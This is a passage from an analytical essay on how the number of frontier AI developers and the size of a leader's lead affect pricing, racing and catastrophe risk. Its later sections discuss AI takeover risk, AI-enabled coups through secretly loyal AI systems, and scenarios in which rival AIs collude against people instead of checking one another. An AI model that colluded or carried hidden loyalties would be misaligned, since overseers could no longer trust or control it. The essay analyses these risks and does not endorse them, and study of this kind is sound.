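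Misuse is another risk of having many capable developers. Kokotajlo thinks most of it would be manageable, except for biological weapons, where attackers may have the advantage. Under Plan A, the inference centers would log requests in dangerous fields, and the weights would stay secured. Neither measure covers the open-weight models people have already downloaded, which published techniques might make more dangerous. The limits on chips would help only against techniques that need many chips.

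### Getting both governments to agree

Alexander thinks China might accept because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would suit it. The scenario's terms aren't quite a tie, since the US gets 35% of the world's compute and robots, China 20% and everyone else 45%. China's share would be four times what its companies owned at the end of 2025, but several critics whom Mowshowitz discusses doubt that Beijing would sign anything that made American superiority permanent. The US would give up half the 70% that American companies hold in *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz agrees that terms will be hard to find, though he notes that many peace treaties looked impossible until both sides signed.

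A reader of the announcement by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) raised a different problem. A president who believed superintelligence was coming, and whose voters disliked AI companies, might take the companies over. Plan A needs a government strong enough to make the companies publish their secrets but willing to leave the companies in private hands. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 gives little reason to expect such restraint.

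In August the team changed the order of its steps, suggesting that the US start with its own rules and seek a deal with China later, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. One proposal would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A leader could still sell its newest model but couldn't use it to extend its lead, which is almost the reverse of what OpenBrain does.

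## What economists of industrial organization expect

In *AI 2040*, dozens of companies reach the frontier because a treaty makes them publish their methods. Industrial organization is the branch of economics that studies how many firms a market holds and how they compete. Most economists in this field expect that, without a treaty, the market for frontier AI would be an oligopoly, a market with a few sellers, each of which affects the others. Some think it could shrink into a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more.

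### Why there might be few

A developer pays to train a model before it has any customers, and serving each extra customer then costs fairly little. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, called this a classic case of economies of scale, because the training cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows. The same model can also check code, plan holidays and give health advice, so its developer can enter many businesses cheaply.

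Korinek and Vipra cited an estimate that spending on compute to train frontier models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers pay developers $100 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and that each developer must spend $25 billion a year to stay at the front. Four equal companies can break even. If the cost of staying at the front triples every year and the surplus from customers only doubles, then after two years the surplus is $400 billion, each developer's cost is $225 billion, and only one company can cover it. If both triple, four can still break even. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear which would grow faster.

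Korinek and Vipra saw signs that some companies had already made this calculation. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a license. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra thought an important reason for these deals was that the market could support fewer and fewer developers.

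Chips and skilled people are scarce too, and a company that has one finds it easier to get the other. Researchers want good colleagues and enough chips to run their experiments, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them away.

User data could also favor the leader, since more customers provide more feedback, which improves the model and attracts more customers. Korinek and Vipra thought this loop matters for AI models as it does for online platforms, but noted that user data isn't the main source of model improvement. They also cited the economist Joshua Gans's result that learning from data can favor the company that is behind if each extra batch of data helps much less than the last. For example, a developer with a million corrected conversations may learn much more from another million than a developer with a billion would.

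In his research survey *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2024) concluded that whether one firm gains lasting market power depends mainly on whether firms can trade data. If a newcomer can buy the kind of data the leader has collected, the leader's early start is worth less. Gans didn't predict whether there would be few firms or many.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025), in *Old Moats for New Models*, were more definite and expected a highly concentrated market. They started from a question the economist David Teece had asked in 1986, which is who profits from an invention. The inventor does if it can stop others from copying. If it can't, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the other things needed to sell the invention, which Teece called complementary assets. Azoulay and his co-authors thought patents and secrecy would not keep rivals out of AI for long, but they listed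 six such assets that a few large firms might control:

- the chips and software for training
- the means to run models for customers
- safety procedures
- the tests by which everyone measures models
- training data that isn't public
- feedback from users

On this view, newcomers would mostly build applications on top of a few companies' models, much as they now build apps for two companies' phones. Safety rules could make this concentration worse. Azoulay and colleagues compared them to Europe's privacy law, after which the market for web services became more concentrated because established firms could comply more easily.

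They thought the best hope for a more open market was a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away to hurt its rivals, and they had Meta in mind. Meta has since moved toward closed models, but Chinese developers have taken over that role, so what they hoped for has partly happened. They also allowed that the most important assets may not exist yet, in which case newcomers could replace today's leaders. They still expected only a few firms at the top.

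### Why there might be several

Korinek and Vipra revised their account of the market within about a year. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), they expected the market for the most advanced models to be highly concentrated. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4. The best model on a leaderboard of side-by-side comparisons would beat the fourth-best only about 58% of the time. The revised version describes fierce competition, but still finds strong forces toward concentration later on.

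They thought the market was close to Bertrand competition, in which firms sell the same product and undercut each other until the price only just covers the cost of serving a customer. In less than 20 months, OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of GPT-4's output by 92%. Prices kept falling after they wrote. According to the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

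Price competition this fierce also makes it harder for many firms to survive, because it leaves them no profit to pay for the next training run. Without outside funding, some of them have to leave the market. Korinek and Vipra pointed out that online platforms lost heavily for years before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits, and that the hope of those profits had drawn so many entrants. A crowded market with low prices can therefore later become concentrated.

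Firms can avoid this if customers see their products as different, and prices in 2026 suggest that customers do. According to Matsuoka, Anthropic's best models cost $25 to $30 per million output tokens in late May, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost between 9 and 18 cents. Customers would not pay more than a hundred times as much for the same product. But this mostly shows that they distinguish expensive models from cheap ones. It is weaker evidence that they see much difference between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's.

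Customers who use several models also make it hard for any one developer to dominate. Matsuoka notes that businesses can send each request to whichever model suits it and can change suppliers in days. Korinek and Vipra expected customers to switch less readily, partly because people who pay a flat monthly fee for one chatbot are reluctant to pay for a second. Both may be right, since a company can switch the model its software uses more easily than a person can give up a familiar chatbot.

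Rich newcomers can enter the market. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three top-ranked models, which Korinek and Vipra took as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could reach the frontier. Meta could afford to give its models away because it earns its money from advertising. How long newcomers can keep entering depends on the cost, which is far higher than in 2023.

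The OECD's figures support both sides. It counted 47 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar work in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number whose models offered the best quality available at their price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually held such a position for only a few months. A cheap, modest model counts if nothing better costs as little, so this number doesn't measure how many companies are near the very top. The OECD called the market "highly oligopolistic" and expected the risks to competition to grow, mainly because so few firms control the chips and the cloud.

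### How rivals change what each company spends

A few companies may compete much harder or much less hard than many would. Economists have studied this since the 1970s with models of patent races, in which several firms spend money on research and the first to make a discovery wins a prize. The models apply to any race with one large prize, even if no one files a patent.

Two of the best-known models make opposite predictions about how a company's research spending changes when more rivals enter. In Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each company commits its whole research budget at the start. A larger budget makes an early discovery more likely but does not guarantee one. When more rivals enter, each company is more likely to lose its money, so it commits less. Total spending still rises because there are more companies, so the discovery comes sooner on average.

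In *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980), Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption by having each company pay for research year by year until somebody wins. In their model, more rivals make staying in the race worth less, so each company has more to gain from winning now and spends more on research.

The table applies both models to the same invented numbers. The prize is $100 billion, the interest rate is 10%, and a company that spends $25 billion makes the discovery after two years on average. Quadrupling its spending halves the average wait.

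| Companies in the race | Each pays once, at the start | Average wait for the discovery | Each pays every year until someone wins | Average wait for the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $12.3 billion | 17 months | $12.9 billion a year | 17 months |
| 3 | $10.5 billion | 12 months | $16.7 billion a year | 10 months |
| 5 | $7.6 billion | 9 months | $20.0 billion a year | 5 months |

AI companies pay in both ways. A data center contract that requires payment even for unused capacity is close to Loury's case, while salaries and short-term chip rentals are closer to Lee and Wilde's. So it's unclear from the theory whether an extra rival makes each developer race harder. Both models do imply that more developers bring the breakthrough forward, which matters for any forecast that adds companies to the race without changing its dates.

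Both models also assume that the runner-up gets nothing and that past research doesn't improve a company's chances. A company that has done research for five years has the same chance of succeeding next month as one that started yesterday with the same budget. Nobody can be ahead in such a race, so the models can't show what a lead is worth.

### When a small lead ends the race

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole showed that even a tiny head start can make a rival give up at once if the rival has no way to leapfrog the leader.

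Suppose the prize is again $100 billion and goes to the first company to finish ten steps of research. A company can do one step a month for $4 billion, or two steps a month for $12 billion. Company A has nine steps left and company B has ten.

If A kept to the slow pace, B could sprint, finish in five months for $60 billion, and make a $40 billion profit. But A would see B sprinting and sprint too. A would then finish in four and a half months for $54 billion and make a $46 billion profit, while B would have spent $54 billion and won nothing. B can work this out, so it never enters the race. A then takes nine months at the slow pace and makes a $64 billion profit. A one-step lead therefore gives A a monopoly, and the research takes twice as long as it would have if both had sprinted.

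The result changes if A can't see what B is doing. If A learned of B's sprint a month late, B would have caught up. If it learned two months late, B would have six steps left and A seven, and A would be the one that couldn't win. So A can't safely slow down, and B has a reason to try.

This second version looks more like frontier AI. Companies see one another's products, but they learn about internal models late or not at all, as with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before April 2026. Secrecy makes it harder for followers to copy a leader, but it also stops the leader from knowing when it could safely slow down. If companies could watch one another's progress closely without sharing their methods, a single leader might emerge, because the others would see that they had lost.

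Luck can also give a trailing company reason to stay in the race. Suppose that, instead of ten predictable steps, the prize requires breakthroughs that arrive at random. Each company makes one a year on average and spends $20 billion a year while it stays in. A needs one more breakthrough and B needs two. Each breakthrough is equally likely to come from either company, so B has a one-in-four chance of making the next two and winning the $100 billion prize. That chance is worth $25 billion. The race lasts nine months on average, which costs B $15 billion, so B should stay in. If B needed three breakthroughs, its chance would be worth $12.5 billion and the race would cost it $17.5 billion on average, so it should quit.

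AI research has features of both races. Adding more chips improves a model fairly predictably, which favors a well-funded leader. New methods, such as the reasoning models OpenAI introduced in 2024, arrive less predictably and give a follower a chance to overtake. Azoulay and his co-authors also thought a moving frontier might let laggards leapfrog the pioneers, but added that a laggard with a clever idea would still need its own chips to use it.

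### Counting the companies

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal companies score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is often easier to picture. US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, a threshold equivalent to between five and six equal companies.

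Akimitsu calculated the index for several layers of the AI industry. The 2025 figure for countries below is based on the release counts in the same paper, with 79 of 164 models from Chinese organizations and 68 from American ones.

| What the shares measure | Index | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released, by developer, 2025 | About 490 | 20 developers |
| Use on the OpenRouter platform, by developer, July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 developers |
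| Frontier models released, by country, 2025 | At least 4,040 | 2.5 countries |
| Frontier models released, by country, January to July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 countries |

Twenty developers is far more than the three companies with the strongest models in late 2026. A count of releases gives a little-used model the same weight as the best one, so a company that releases one superb model a year is counted as having less than 1% of the market. A list of 164 models in a year must also include many that are far from the best. The figure of 490 therefore reflects how many organizations can build large models, and is little help in forecasting how many could reach superintelligence first.

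The country figures are high because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. Akimitsu called the figure for 2026 provisional because it rests on only 23 models.

The index is much higher if market shares measure revenue instead of use. Matsuoka reports that in late May 2026 Anthropic handled about 11% of the tokens on OpenRouter and collected about 42% of the revenue. It therefore adds 121 points to the index if shares measure use and 1,764 if they measure revenue. An index of revenue would pass 1,800 unless more than 90 companies split the remaining 58% evenly. The difference is similar outside OpenRouter. According to a Mozilla report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4% of the revenue.

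The result also depends on how the market is defined. Epoch AI's estimates of the chips that five American developers were using at the end of 2025 give an index of about 2,200 if those five are the whole market. If the market is all the AI chips in the world, the same five companies contribute about 325 to the index.

A concentration index based on revenue is most useful for judging who can pay for the next model, and one based on use for judging whose products people would miss. Neither covers models that companies don't release, so in a scenario like *AI 2027* the index could suggest healthy competition until the end. Akimitsu also cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone doesn't reliably measure market power, since a firm may have a large share because it is good.

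Akimitsu's main finding is that the developers' suppliers are much more concentrated than the developers themselves. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, does about 90% of it. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000, because only the Dutch company ASML makes them. A developer's position at the frontier therefore depends partly on suppliers it can't replace. Akimitsu thought the danger was losing the supply altogether rather than paying more for it. American antitrust law can't do much about this, because the suppliers are abroad.

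### Two forecasts of an oligopoly

*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models two developers who choose how capable to make their AI, then set prices, and pay for electricity. The paper is mainly about renewable energy, but it compares this market with one that has a single developer. Each of the two developers gains less from making its AI more capable than a single developer would, because it sells to only part of the market and because competition limits what it earns from the extra capability. The two are therefore more sensitive to the cost of electricity.

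How much this matters depends on the size of the market. In a large market, both developers still push to the highest capability the model allows. A small market has enough revenue for only one developer. In a market between these sizes, competition keeps at least one developer below that level. In one of Gui and Dai's worked cases, the market counts as large above about $170 billion. They considered a market that large plausible because American AI investment reached $286 billion in 2025, although the amount investors put in is not the same as the amount customers will pay.

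Gui and Dai's result seems to contradict Lee and Wilde, whose model has each company spending more when it has rivals. The results differ because Gui and Dai's developers share a market and both keep selling, so a rival reduces the reward for extra capability. In Lee and Wilde's model only one company can win the prize, so a rival makes it more urgent to win soon. A forecaster who thinks of AI as a product should expect competition to slow each developer's scaling somewhat, and one who thinks of superintelligence as a single prize should expect competition to speed it up.

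Matsuoka assigns probabilities to five scenarios for how the industry might look by 2030. The two most likely, at 25% each, are an oligopoly with changing leaders (the "Rotating Landlord Oligopoly") and a crash in which demand disappoints and cheap models pull prices down. The others are a boom that uses up all the new capacity (20%), a market in which most of the profit moves from models to the systems built around them (18%), and a split between an American and a Chinese market (12%).

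The landlords in that scenario own computing hardware, and most of them are not the developers with the best models. Matsuoka compared the cost of running AI on chips a company has already paid off with the cost on chips a newcomer has just bought. In 2026 the old chips cost about 5 cents per petabyte of data moved through memory and the new ones about 17 cents, or 3.2 times as much. The gap narrows to about 1.9 times in 2027, then widens to about three times by 2029 as a newer generation of chips is paid off. The owner of last cycle's chips can always undercut a newcomer, so the advantage passes from one established owner to another.

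The analysis therefore doesn't predict that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will keep taking turns in the lead. In this scenario, developers without their own data centers rent from companies that have them, as Anthropic does from SpaceX. The OECD's finding that a model keeps its place for only a few months is better evidence that the lead changes among developers.

### Prices without a takeoff, takeoffs without prices

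Most economic models of AI leave out the possibility that matters most in takeoff scenarios, that AI speeds up its own development. Gui and Dai's model covers a single period and has a fixed limit on capability. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, used a growth model that takes AI's capability as given to ask when governments could fund large public benefits from AI profits. Athey and Scott Morton, in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, treated AI as something a country imports, to study how the seller's market power affects wages and prices there. These choices are reasonable for questions about taxes and wages, but a model that takes the speed of AI progress as given can't be used to predict whether one developer will pull away.

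The scenarios, by contrast, largely leave out market pressure. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain cuts its prices when rivals come close, but no rival takes its customers by cutting prices, no newcomer like xAI enters, and its backers have no reason to stop funding it. Customers matter more in Veld's version, where Elaris keeps its AI's reasoning readable because buyers want reliability.

Korinek and Vipra came closest to joining the two, though without a formal model. Alongside the usual reasons for concentration, they described an "intelligence feedback loop", which works like OpenBrain's compounding lead. In the extreme case, they expected this loop to produce a large monopoly, as long as further progress doesn't become harder too quickly. They suggested that governments could weaken the loop by making developers share research results and by giving outsiders quick access to the leader's best tools.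 Two years later, *AI 2040* proposed something similar for safety reasons. The OECD also lists self-improving AI among the risks to competition but doesn't model it.

The race with random breakthroughs gives a rough idea of what a joint model might show. Suppose company A still needs one breakthrough and company B two, B still spends $20 billion a year, and the prize is still $100 billion, but A's internal AI now lets it make breakthroughs k times as often as B. B's chance of winning falls to 1/(1+k)², and staying in the race is no longer worth the cost to B once k passes 3. A feedback loop can therefore produce a monopoly well before anyone reaches superintelligence, because the follower's investors stop paying.

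How long a follower should stay in the race depends heavily on the size of the prize. If it were $1 trillion, B should stay in until A was 48 times as fast. People who expect AI to be an ordinary, if very large, business should therefore expect followers to drop out fairly early, but people who expect the winner to control the future should expect followers to keep going even when they are almost certain to lose, as long as someone will lend them the money. A government might keep lending long after private investors had stopped.

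## How the number of developers and the size of the lead change the risk

Investors and governments that keep a trailing developer in the race make the leader hurry, but they also keep the leader from becoming the only owner of the strongest AI. The scenarios below assume different industry structures and describe different ways things could go wrong.

| Scenario | Frontier developers | Lead | Role of the state | Main catastrophe |
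|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | One | 2 to 3 months over China | Joins the oversight committee | Misaligned AI kills nearly everyone |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | One, after a forced merger | Lost, then regained | Moves rivals' compute to the leader | A small committee holds power |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Two or three, merging into one | Two years at best | Runs the project | An authoritarian state wins |
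| Veld's three leaders | Three | 1 month | Orders tests and picks a company to back | Misaligned AIs threaten war and keep most of space |
| Critch's production web | Many automated firms | None that lasts | Too slow to step in | Gradual loss of control, then extinction |
| Europe 2031 | A few, with open followers | At least 9 months over open models | Bans open frontier models | A wave of cyberattacks |
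| *AI 2040* | Dozens | Small, by treaty | Sets the pace | The treaty collapses and a sudden race follows |

When one developer is far ahead, the danger is that its AI escapes control or that the people who own the AI use it to rule everyone else. When a few developers are close together, the main danger is haste, and also war if they belong to rival countries. With many developers, or open models close behind the leaders, criminals get dangerous tools sooner and nobody can stop a slow drift away from human control.

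The writers chose both the industry structure and the ending, though, so the table can't show that one causes the other. In a mathematical model, a reader can change the number of developers and hold everything else fixed.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

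A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the outcome of the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

In a Nash equilibrium, each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others pick. Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, which Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 was close to the real situation. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of an equally safe rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it does win, its AI is more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses an expected ε/n. The gain equals the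 loss when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With three teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of two thirds, so the chance of disaster is one third. With five teams, it is 60%. Extra teams raise the danger because each team is less likely to win, so its own low safety is less likely to cause a disaster, while lowering safety improves its chances of winning as much as before.

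Armstrong and colleagues then gave the teams more information. With the same μ and e, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the winner's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. A runner-up that takes no precautions scores its full capability, so at e = 1 the highest safety level the leader can choose without falling behind equals its lead. The average lead among n teams is μ/(n + 1), which for μ = 2 is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Adding teams therefore shrinks the lead on average and makes the winner less careful.

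Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to finish first. With μ (how much skill matters) at 5 and e (enmity) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams, 1.6% with three and 1.3% with five. More information can also lower the risk when enmity is low and skill matters little. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the chance is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if every team knows all the teams' capabilities. It is lower still, at 50%, if no team knows any capability, including its own.

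Lowering enmity can cut the danger more than reducing the number of teams. In the no-information case with μ at 2, halving enmity cuts the danger with five teams from 60% to 20%, while removing two of the five teams cuts it only to 33%. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing technology and merging into joint projects.

The teams in this model choose their safety level once and can't react to one another. Only the winner's AI can do any harm, so the other teams' AIs neither add dangers of their own nor provide protection.

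### Newer models

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

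In their model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they may also lower the risk, because each firm can put more into safety. Above the critical market size, more resources raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry of two or three developers and lower it in a crowded one.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race in which each lab chooses how much of its compute goes to making AI more capable. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and it bears only part of the danger that its speed adds.

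| Who sets the pace | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% risk for three labs from an example by the AI Futures Project, and the other rows depend on this assumption. When Gan started from 25% instead, a common rule still cut the risk to about 4%, but the reduction was 21 percentage points instead of 69. Under the common rule, labs would put only 0.06% of their compute into capability research, which is close to halting it.

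If only one of the three labs adopts the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The labs in this model can't change course during the race, so a rival can't respond to one lab's restraint by slowing down too.

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined a White House accord on superintelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by independent board committees. The accord is voluntary and does not address the speed of development, so racing may limit how much it reduces risk. In Gan's model, even raising the share of compute that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk only to 54%, because the labs respond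 by racing harder.

In other recent models, information can make a race safer, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues found. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that, once the danger is high enough, each prefer to stop if the other will too. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a definite point. If they find out only after a delay, both may race until disaster is certain, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival noticing in time. But faster detection doesn't always help, because when the firms only partly trust each other, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

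In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and start again. In the cautious equilibrium, the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. This equilibrium is harder to sustain if firms hide new models for a while before releasing them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

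The disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues comes mostly from how often developers choose. Teams that choose once can use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take, while firms that choose repeatedly can use it to reward restraint. Frontier developers make new choices all the time, so the newer models fit them better. But to reward restraint, developers need to see one another's internal work, and they mostly can't.

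### The lead as a safety budget

A leader can use its lead for safety by pausing until a rival is about to overtake it. If the rival moves at the leader's old pace without any help, a three-month lead allows a three-month pause. If the rival has been copying the leader, it slows down once there is nothing new to copy, so the pause can last longer. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) puts the American lead over China at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year, roughly double the lead, to catch up if American companies halted. Under the copying equation from *Agreements Have a Clock*, the pause can also be longer than the lead.

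Gan's paper models the effect of a pause at the start of takeoff with an equation in which each month of safety work removes about 8% of the remaining danger. The table applies this equation to three leads, starting from a 75% chance of catastrophe with no pause.

| Lead | If the rival doesn't need the leader | If the rival depends on copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1-month pause, 72% risk | 2-month pause, 69% risk |
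| 3 months | 3-month pause, 66% risk | 6-month pause, 57% risk |
| 9 months | 9-month pause, 48% risk | 18-month pause, 27% risk |

Gan fitted the equation to two judgments by the AI Futures Project, 75% at full speed and about 40% under strict regulation, and assumed that the regulation works like a 12-month pause. The percentages are only as reliable as those guesses, and they don't account for what the rival's AI does after it catches up. If the guesses are roughly right, a one-month lead adds almost no safety. Kokotajlo thinks making superintelligence safe would take more than a year, and only the longest pause in the table allows that much time.

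An American company acting alone can't use the whole American lead over China to slow down. Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models were about level in November, so if one of them paused alone, the other would probably pass it long before any Chinese company did. The United States could use a lead of four to eight months only if every American developer slowed down together.

The AI Futures Project has suggested several ways to make them do so. The government could, for example, require each company to use 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, and to publish that research. Auditors would then not need to judge whether a project is really about safety, because a company gains little from capability research it must share with competitors. Each company would have 5% of its compute left for private capability work.

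Another proposal is to limit how much risk each company may run, as estimated by outside assessors. In the Project's example, three companies each run about a 1% risk of an irreversible AI takeover per month. Over 18 months, the total risk is about 42% if the risks are independent. Under the same limit, it would be about 17% with one company and 84% with ten, so the limit per company has to get stricter as the number of companies grows to keep the total the same.

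A developer far enough ahead to pause may still not do so. It may not know how large its lead is, since rivals hide their best models, and its customers and investors may leave if its models stop improving. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders refuse a treaty because they are winning, which suggests that a longer lead can make a developer less willing to stop, even though it makes stopping easier.

The AI Futures Project thinks a pause is most useful late in takeoff, because the danger is greater then and smarter AIs can help with the safety work. But a leader that saves its lead for later might lose it if someone steals its model, or might not notice when it is time to pause. Fixed limits on compute avoid that problem, but they slow companies down mostly at lower levels of capability, when the extra time is least useful.

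*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a much wider range of risk than the table does. It puts the risk of an AI takeover at 75% with almost no dedicated safety effort and at 7% with about ten years of internationally coordinated safety work, which is more time than any company could get from its own lead.

### Who could use the AI to seize power

A longer lead makes an accident less likely if the leader uses the time well, but it also gives the leader's owners more power over everyone else. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identified three ways in which AI could remove that obstacle:

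- Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people rely on.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than the top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy or hacking.

*AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's summary of its report, lists leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. It warns that even established democracies are at risk.

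Competition between developers helps most against the risk that one group has exclusive access to the most capable AI. If three companies have similar models, a plotter at one of them faces opponents with AI about as good. Rivals might also discover that a company's AI is secretly loyal to someone, since they have the skill to check and a reason to publish what they find. But competition does little to stop a president from acquiring an army of obedient AI soldiers, because one willing supplier is enough. It also doesn't help if a few executives control what their company's AI does, unless someone outside finds out in time.

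### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single merged project with several competing ones. A merger would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside the merged project could still compete. Regulation might make the race less intense without a merger.

The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling chips should make the American project faster and its lead longer, so it could pause later without falling behind. But China might merge its own companies in response, and a large government project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If politicians justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to stop the project at a critical point.

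It isn't clear that merging the projects would protect their models from theft. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it could have more people and buildings for spies to get at.

Forethought was more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Competing companies sell good AI to the public because they would otherwise lose customers. A single project could promise to do the same, and to accept outside checks, but it could later break those promises without going out of business. Mainly for this reason, Forethought tentatively concluded that a merger would probably do more harm than good. It stressed how uncertain this conclusion was and said no one should be very confident that a merger would be good.

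That conclusion depends on how dangerous misaligned AI is. Forethought assumed that a merger wouldn't reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much. A reader who accepts Gan's estimates of a 53% risk with two labs and 75% with three would expect a larger benefit from having fewer projects, and might tolerate more concentration of power to get it.

### Can rival AIs check one another?

Several strong AIs might be safer than one if each monitors the others. In Veld's scenario, a rival company's model helps expose Agent-4. Forethought pointed out that companies have commercial reasons to test one another's products, and to publish safety research so that they look more responsible.

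This works only if at least one of the systems is trustworthy. As with Veld's three companies, extra developers add less protection if they all use similar methods, because their AIs would tend to share the same flaws. Followers that train on a leader's outputs could copy its flaws along with its abilities.

Similar systems could also make companies less careful. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that companies are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are more alike. They also found that companies can wait too long because each wants to learn from its rivals' mistakes.

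Even AIs with different flaws might work together against people. The American and Chinese systems in *AI 2027* make such a deal, and so do Agent-4 and Deep-1 in Veld's version. These are stories, not evidence that real systems would collude, but they describe a way mutual checks could fail that adding more companies wouldn't prevent. An honest system can report an offer to collude, but the report helps only if people can tell which system to believe.

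### Studies that vary the structure

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues from the research organization RAND, describes eight possible worlds after AGI, designed to differ in how centralized AI development is. A summary on geopolitic.ro (2025) gives three of them. In "The New '90s", centralized development strengthens the United States and leaves others trailing. In "Cold War 2", decentralized development strengthens its rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", the world stops developing AGI after a large AI malfunction.

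RAND asked which countries would gain power, so its scenarios are less useful for judging which structure is safest for everyone. "The New '90s" is a good outcome for the United States, but a coup would be hardest to resist in that kind of world, where a single leader has little to fear from rivals.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* varies whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. Each of its five scenarios has two endings, so the same structure can lead to very different results.

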